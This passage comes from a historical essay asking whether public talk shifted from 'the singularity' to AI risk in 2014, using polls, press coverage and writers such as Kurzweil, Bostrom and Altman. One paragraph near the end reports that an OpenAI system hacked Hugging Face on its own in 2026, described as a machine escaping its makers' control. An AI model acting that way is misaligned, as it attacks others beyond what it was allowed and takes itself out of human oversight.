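Opinion polls give some idea of whether the warnings reached people outside the press. In *Young people most worried about A.I. apocalypse* (2014), published on 15 December, two weeks after the BBC interview, YouGov quoted Hawking's prediction and asked Americans whether they agreed with it. Monmouth University interviewed 1,005 American adults in the spring of 2015 without mentioning Hawking or Musk, and Monmouth University (2023) repeated the question eight years later. In a February 2016 poll reported by CBS News, 1,021 people were asked to choose between two threats.

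| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2014 | Would AI bring about the end of humanity, as Hawking had warned? | 27% probably would, 50% probably would not |
| Monmouth, March–April 2015 | How worried are you that AI could threaten the existence of the human race? | 44% very or somewhat worried, 55% not |
| CBS News, February 2016 | Which is the greater threat to humanity, human or artificial intelligence? | Two in three said human, 30% artificial |
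| Monmouth, early 2023 | The 2015 question again | 55% at least somewhat worried |

The first two results do not mean that worry rose from 27 to 44 per cent in four months, because many people worry about things they don't think are probable. The CBS poll was also partly a joke. It asked where people would hide from a robot army, and 3 per cent chose Stephen Hawking's house.

All four polls came after the op-ed, so they cannot show whether opinion changed in 2014. The only earlier comparison is from 1987, when another pollster asked whether AI would do more good or more harm. Between then and 2015, the share who expected more good fell from 20 to 11 per cent, while the share who expected more harm rose slightly, from 39 to 42 per cent. Most of the shift was towards expecting equal amounts of good and harm, and it could have happened at any time in those 28 years.

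Monmouth's 2015 poll gives some reason to doubt that a year of headlines about Hawking and Musk had frightened people. Only 12 per cent of respondents had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, and 35 per cent had heard nothing. Those who had heard a lot were about as worried as everyone else, at 44 per cent, compared with 42 per cent of those who had heard a little and 47 per cent of those who had heard nothing.

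These figures do not rule out an effect. The group who had heard a lot contained only about 120 people, so its result could easily be off by nine points. Graduates were also more likely to have heard a lot and much less likely to worry, which might have hidden some alarm caused by the headlines. Still, nothing in the poll suggests that the warnings of 2014 had changed what most Americans thought. Within two weeks of Hawking's most famous warning, YouGov similarly found that half of Americans disagreed with him. The exception was people under 30, 38 per cent of whom thought human life would be at risk, compared with 17 per cent of those over 65.

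The rise to 55 per cent in Monmouth's 2023 poll is much clearer, but it could have happened at any time after 2015. When the poll was taken, ChatGPT had been out for only a few months, and Hinton had not yet left Google to give his warning.

### Who gave the warnings

The people in the news did change in 2014. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post from May 2015, describes the change from the perspective of people who had been worried for years. Critics had usually told them to come back when anyone believed this "besides random Internet crackpots". After Gates, Hawking and Musk said they were concerned, critics replied that no real AI expert agreed.

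That second response was common in the press itself. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) complained of shrill headlines that kept quoting "the same non-AI researchers", and named Musk and Hawking. The blog post takes the opposite side of the argument but gives the same account of whom journalists were quoting. Galanos, who also criticizes such "expanding experts", starts a chronology of their warnings in 2014, so it can't show how that year differed from 2013.

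The op-ed probably played a small part in this change. Symons, in *What's the big deal with artificial intelligence?*, wrote at the time that it had "only received modest attention" even though two major publications had printed it. In December 2014, Muehlhauser's article for the World Economic Forum described the media as "buzzing" with the idea of AI as an existential threat, and credited Bostrom's book and recent comments by Musk and Hawking. A 2015 University of Georgia newsletter likewise dates Hawking's AI news of 2014 to his BBC interview. If public talk did change in 2014, it changed mainly between August and December.

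Kurzweil also remained in the public debate, answering Hawking in *Time* magazine in December 2014. According to Business Insider's *Human-Level AI Is Coming By 2029*, he expected AI to exist in many forms rather than as a single all-powerful entity, and he thought people still had time to build safeguards. He thought the best preparation was to work on human society, because a peaceful and progressive society would be more likely to build AI with the same goals. He admitted that technology had always done both good and harm, since fire kept people warm but "also burned down our villages".

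Kurzweil's reply is a weak answer to Russell, who worried that well-meaning people would fail to specify what they wanted. A peaceful society could make that mistake as easily as a warlike one, and having many AIs helps only if they don't all share the same fault. But the reply matters for the history because the best-known advocate of the singularity did not deny the danger and was now arguing about safeguards. A 2017 *Fortune* interview with him, which the World Economic Forum (2017) republished, also combines the singularity with AI risk. *Fortune* asks for his opinion on "the A.I. debate" and introduces the moment when computers surpass people as "the singularity".

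Fast's summary for HackerNoon named Kurzweil, Musk and Hawking as people whose extreme views might have too much influence on the public. Musk and Hawking had joined Kurzweil in the press but had not replaced him.

The claim is weakest on whether the press treated AI as a problem to work on. Researchers did, as the Puerto Rico conference and the first grants show. But *Popular Science* complained that CNET and the BBC had put alarming headlines on their reports about the conference's open letter, which it called "not ominous at all". Most people heard about the danger but not about the efforts to reduce it. When Nerlich, who follows science news professionally, began her survey in 2023, she had never heard of "alignment", the researchers' name for making an AI's goals match people's, "apart from in the context of car tyres".

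### The word that never went away

*Transcendence* had a trailer called "Singularity", and some reactions to the op-ed used the same word. Symons quotes James Hamblin of *The Atlantic*, who already had "a hundred thousand things" to be concerned about and asked, "Do I seriously need to add to that a singularity?" *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion* (Cameron, 2014), on the website Singularity Weblog, is a reply to an enthusiast who had coined the term "Hawking Fallacy" for any fearful reaction to human-level AI. The enthusiast expected such an AI to be kind and to bring about the singularity soon afterwards.

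On Kurzweil's own website, by contrast, the Kurzweil Library's *Are we taking AI seriously enough?* (2014) summarised the op-ed on 5 May without objecting to any of it. The summary names all four authors and illustrates their warning with a photograph of an armed drone, but leaves out the word "singularity", which the op-ed uses. It is a fairer account of the op-ed than most newspapers gave, and it suggests that Kurzweil's editors did not see a divide between two camps with different vocabularies.

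After the BBC interview the reverse happened, and some people discussed Hawking's warning about AI in terms of the singularity. On 3 December 2014 a member of a transhumanist mailing list, where people discuss using technology to overcome human limits, forwarded a Fox News article headlined "Artificial intelligence could end human race" under the subject line *hawking on the singularity* (spike, 2014). In *Professor Hawking's Second Singularity*, David Reid, a computer scientist at Liverpool Hope University, played on the word's two meanings, noting that Hawking had taken time off from studying singularities in black holes to comment on the technological one. Reid defined the technological singularity as the point where AI exceeds human intelligence "and control", which makes the danger part of the definition. In The Conversation, Dowe also responded to Hawking by discussing the singularity,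 for which Solomonoff had tried to give a timescale in 1985.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained that he avoided the word "singularity" because people used it in too many senses and it had picked up utopian associations. His critics still used it to describe his views. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) states that Bostrom "has predicted a technological singularity" and argued that it threatens humanity's existence. It defines the singularity as the point at which people build a machine able to redesign itself, after which its intelligence grows exponentially. Good had called this an intelligence explosion. Dennett also titled his 2015 essay on the danger "The Singularity", and Murray Shanahan used the word in the title of his book *The Technological Singularity*, published by MIT Press that year, although he had been at the Puerto Rico conference.

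Later writers continued to mix the vocabularies of the singularity and AI risk. A 2016 article in The Conversation discussed Russell's warnings and used "Transcendence" and "The Technological Singularity" as names for the same moment. When Hawking died, Prisco (2018) quoted the op-ed's passage about "no fundamental limits" in *To Boldly Transcend All Limits* and placed him in the transhumanist tradition. Prisco also reported the op-ed's warnings, but preferred the possibility of people uploading their minds and merging with the machines. Grba, who disapproves of all such speculation, treats superintelligence, the singularity and existential risk as parts of one body of ideas.

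Sam Altman's public language moved from AI risk to the singularity, the opposite of what the claim predicts. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Ten years later, as head of OpenAI, he published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity", in which he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." TechRadar quotes another line, that "the singularity happens bit by bit". For Vinge, the singularity was the point where existing models of the world stop working. One that arrives gradually, while people get used to it, is closer to a soft takeoff. The older word may have suited a company that was building the technology, because Kurzweil had given it hopeful associations that "greatest threat" lacks.

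The word "singularity" returned to ordinary news in 2026. In July, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported Altman's claim days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company, Hugging Face, on its own. Fortune (2026) wrote that remarks by Altman and Musk had brought fresh attention to a term "once associated mostly with science fiction". By November, leaders in Silicon Valley were using it for a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up, Kahn reported in Fortune's *Welcome to the singularity* (2026). Journalists were now writing about the singularity and about a machine that had escaped its makers' control in the same stories, two subjects that Vinge had also joined in 1993.

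### A turning point, a later step or two vocabularies?

The evidence has three plausible readings. Public talk may have turned from the singularity to AI risk in 2014. The change may instead have begun by 2012, with the op-ed as only one step in it. Or the two vocabularies may have existed side by side until ChatGPT made risk the main subject.

The case for a turning point rests on who gave the warnings. Before 2014, a journalist who wanted someone to warn about AI had to call Rees, Bostrom or a person few readers had heard of. That soon changed, as Hawking, Musk and Gates began giving warnings too. But the evidence does not show that the wording of public discussion changed as well, and the polls show no sign of a shift in opinion. The new speakers also emerged mostly in the second half of the year, so Musk's remarks, Bostrom's book and the BBC interview are each more plausible turning points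 than the op-ed.

The dates when institutions were founded or renamed give good support to the earlier date. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists both the founding of the Cambridge centre and the renaming of the Singularity Institute under 2012, though the new name took effect in January 2013. The four institutes recommended in the op-ed also existed already. Nerlich names 2012 as the year when the new centre brought "existential risk" to wide media attention, though her first British article dates from 2007. But it is hard to stop at 2012, because almost any change can be traced to an earlier date. The *New York Times* ran its story about worried computer scientists in 2009, Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002, and Vinge wrote about human extinction in 1993. The earlier date also doesn't explain why the tabloids laughed at the Cambridge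 centre in 2012, while Hawking's warning was serious news around the world two years later. Hawking's fame explains that better than any gradual trend.

The idea that the vocabularies of the singularity and AI risk coexisted until ChatGPT fits the most evidence. Mailing lists, newspapers and computer scientists described the same warnings in different words, and often used both vocabularies in one article. The idea also fits the studies that found the largest measured changes after ChatGPT. But "singularity" came back in 2025 and 2026, when talk of risk was more common than ever, so ChatGPT did not end the coexistence.

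On this evidence, the claim that public talk moved from the singularity to AI risk in 2014 is mostly wrong. People kept talking about the singularity, so risk did not replace it. Risk did become a bigger subject, but in several steps: press interest rose from 2009, well-known people joined the discussion in late 2014, and a much larger shift came after November 2022. A count of both terms in the same newspapers could still overturn this conclusion, for example if the share of AI articles mentioning the singularity fell sharply between 2013 and 2015.

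People who took part in the discussion understandably remember 2014 as the year everything changed. Tegmark had spent that year trying to make AI safety respectable, and the blogger behind Slate Star Codex had grown used to hearing that only cranks cared about it. The change felt sudden to them because strangers stopped ridiculing the subject. Most Americans had no such memory, and in the spring of 2015 about a third of them had heard nothing about recent progress in AI.
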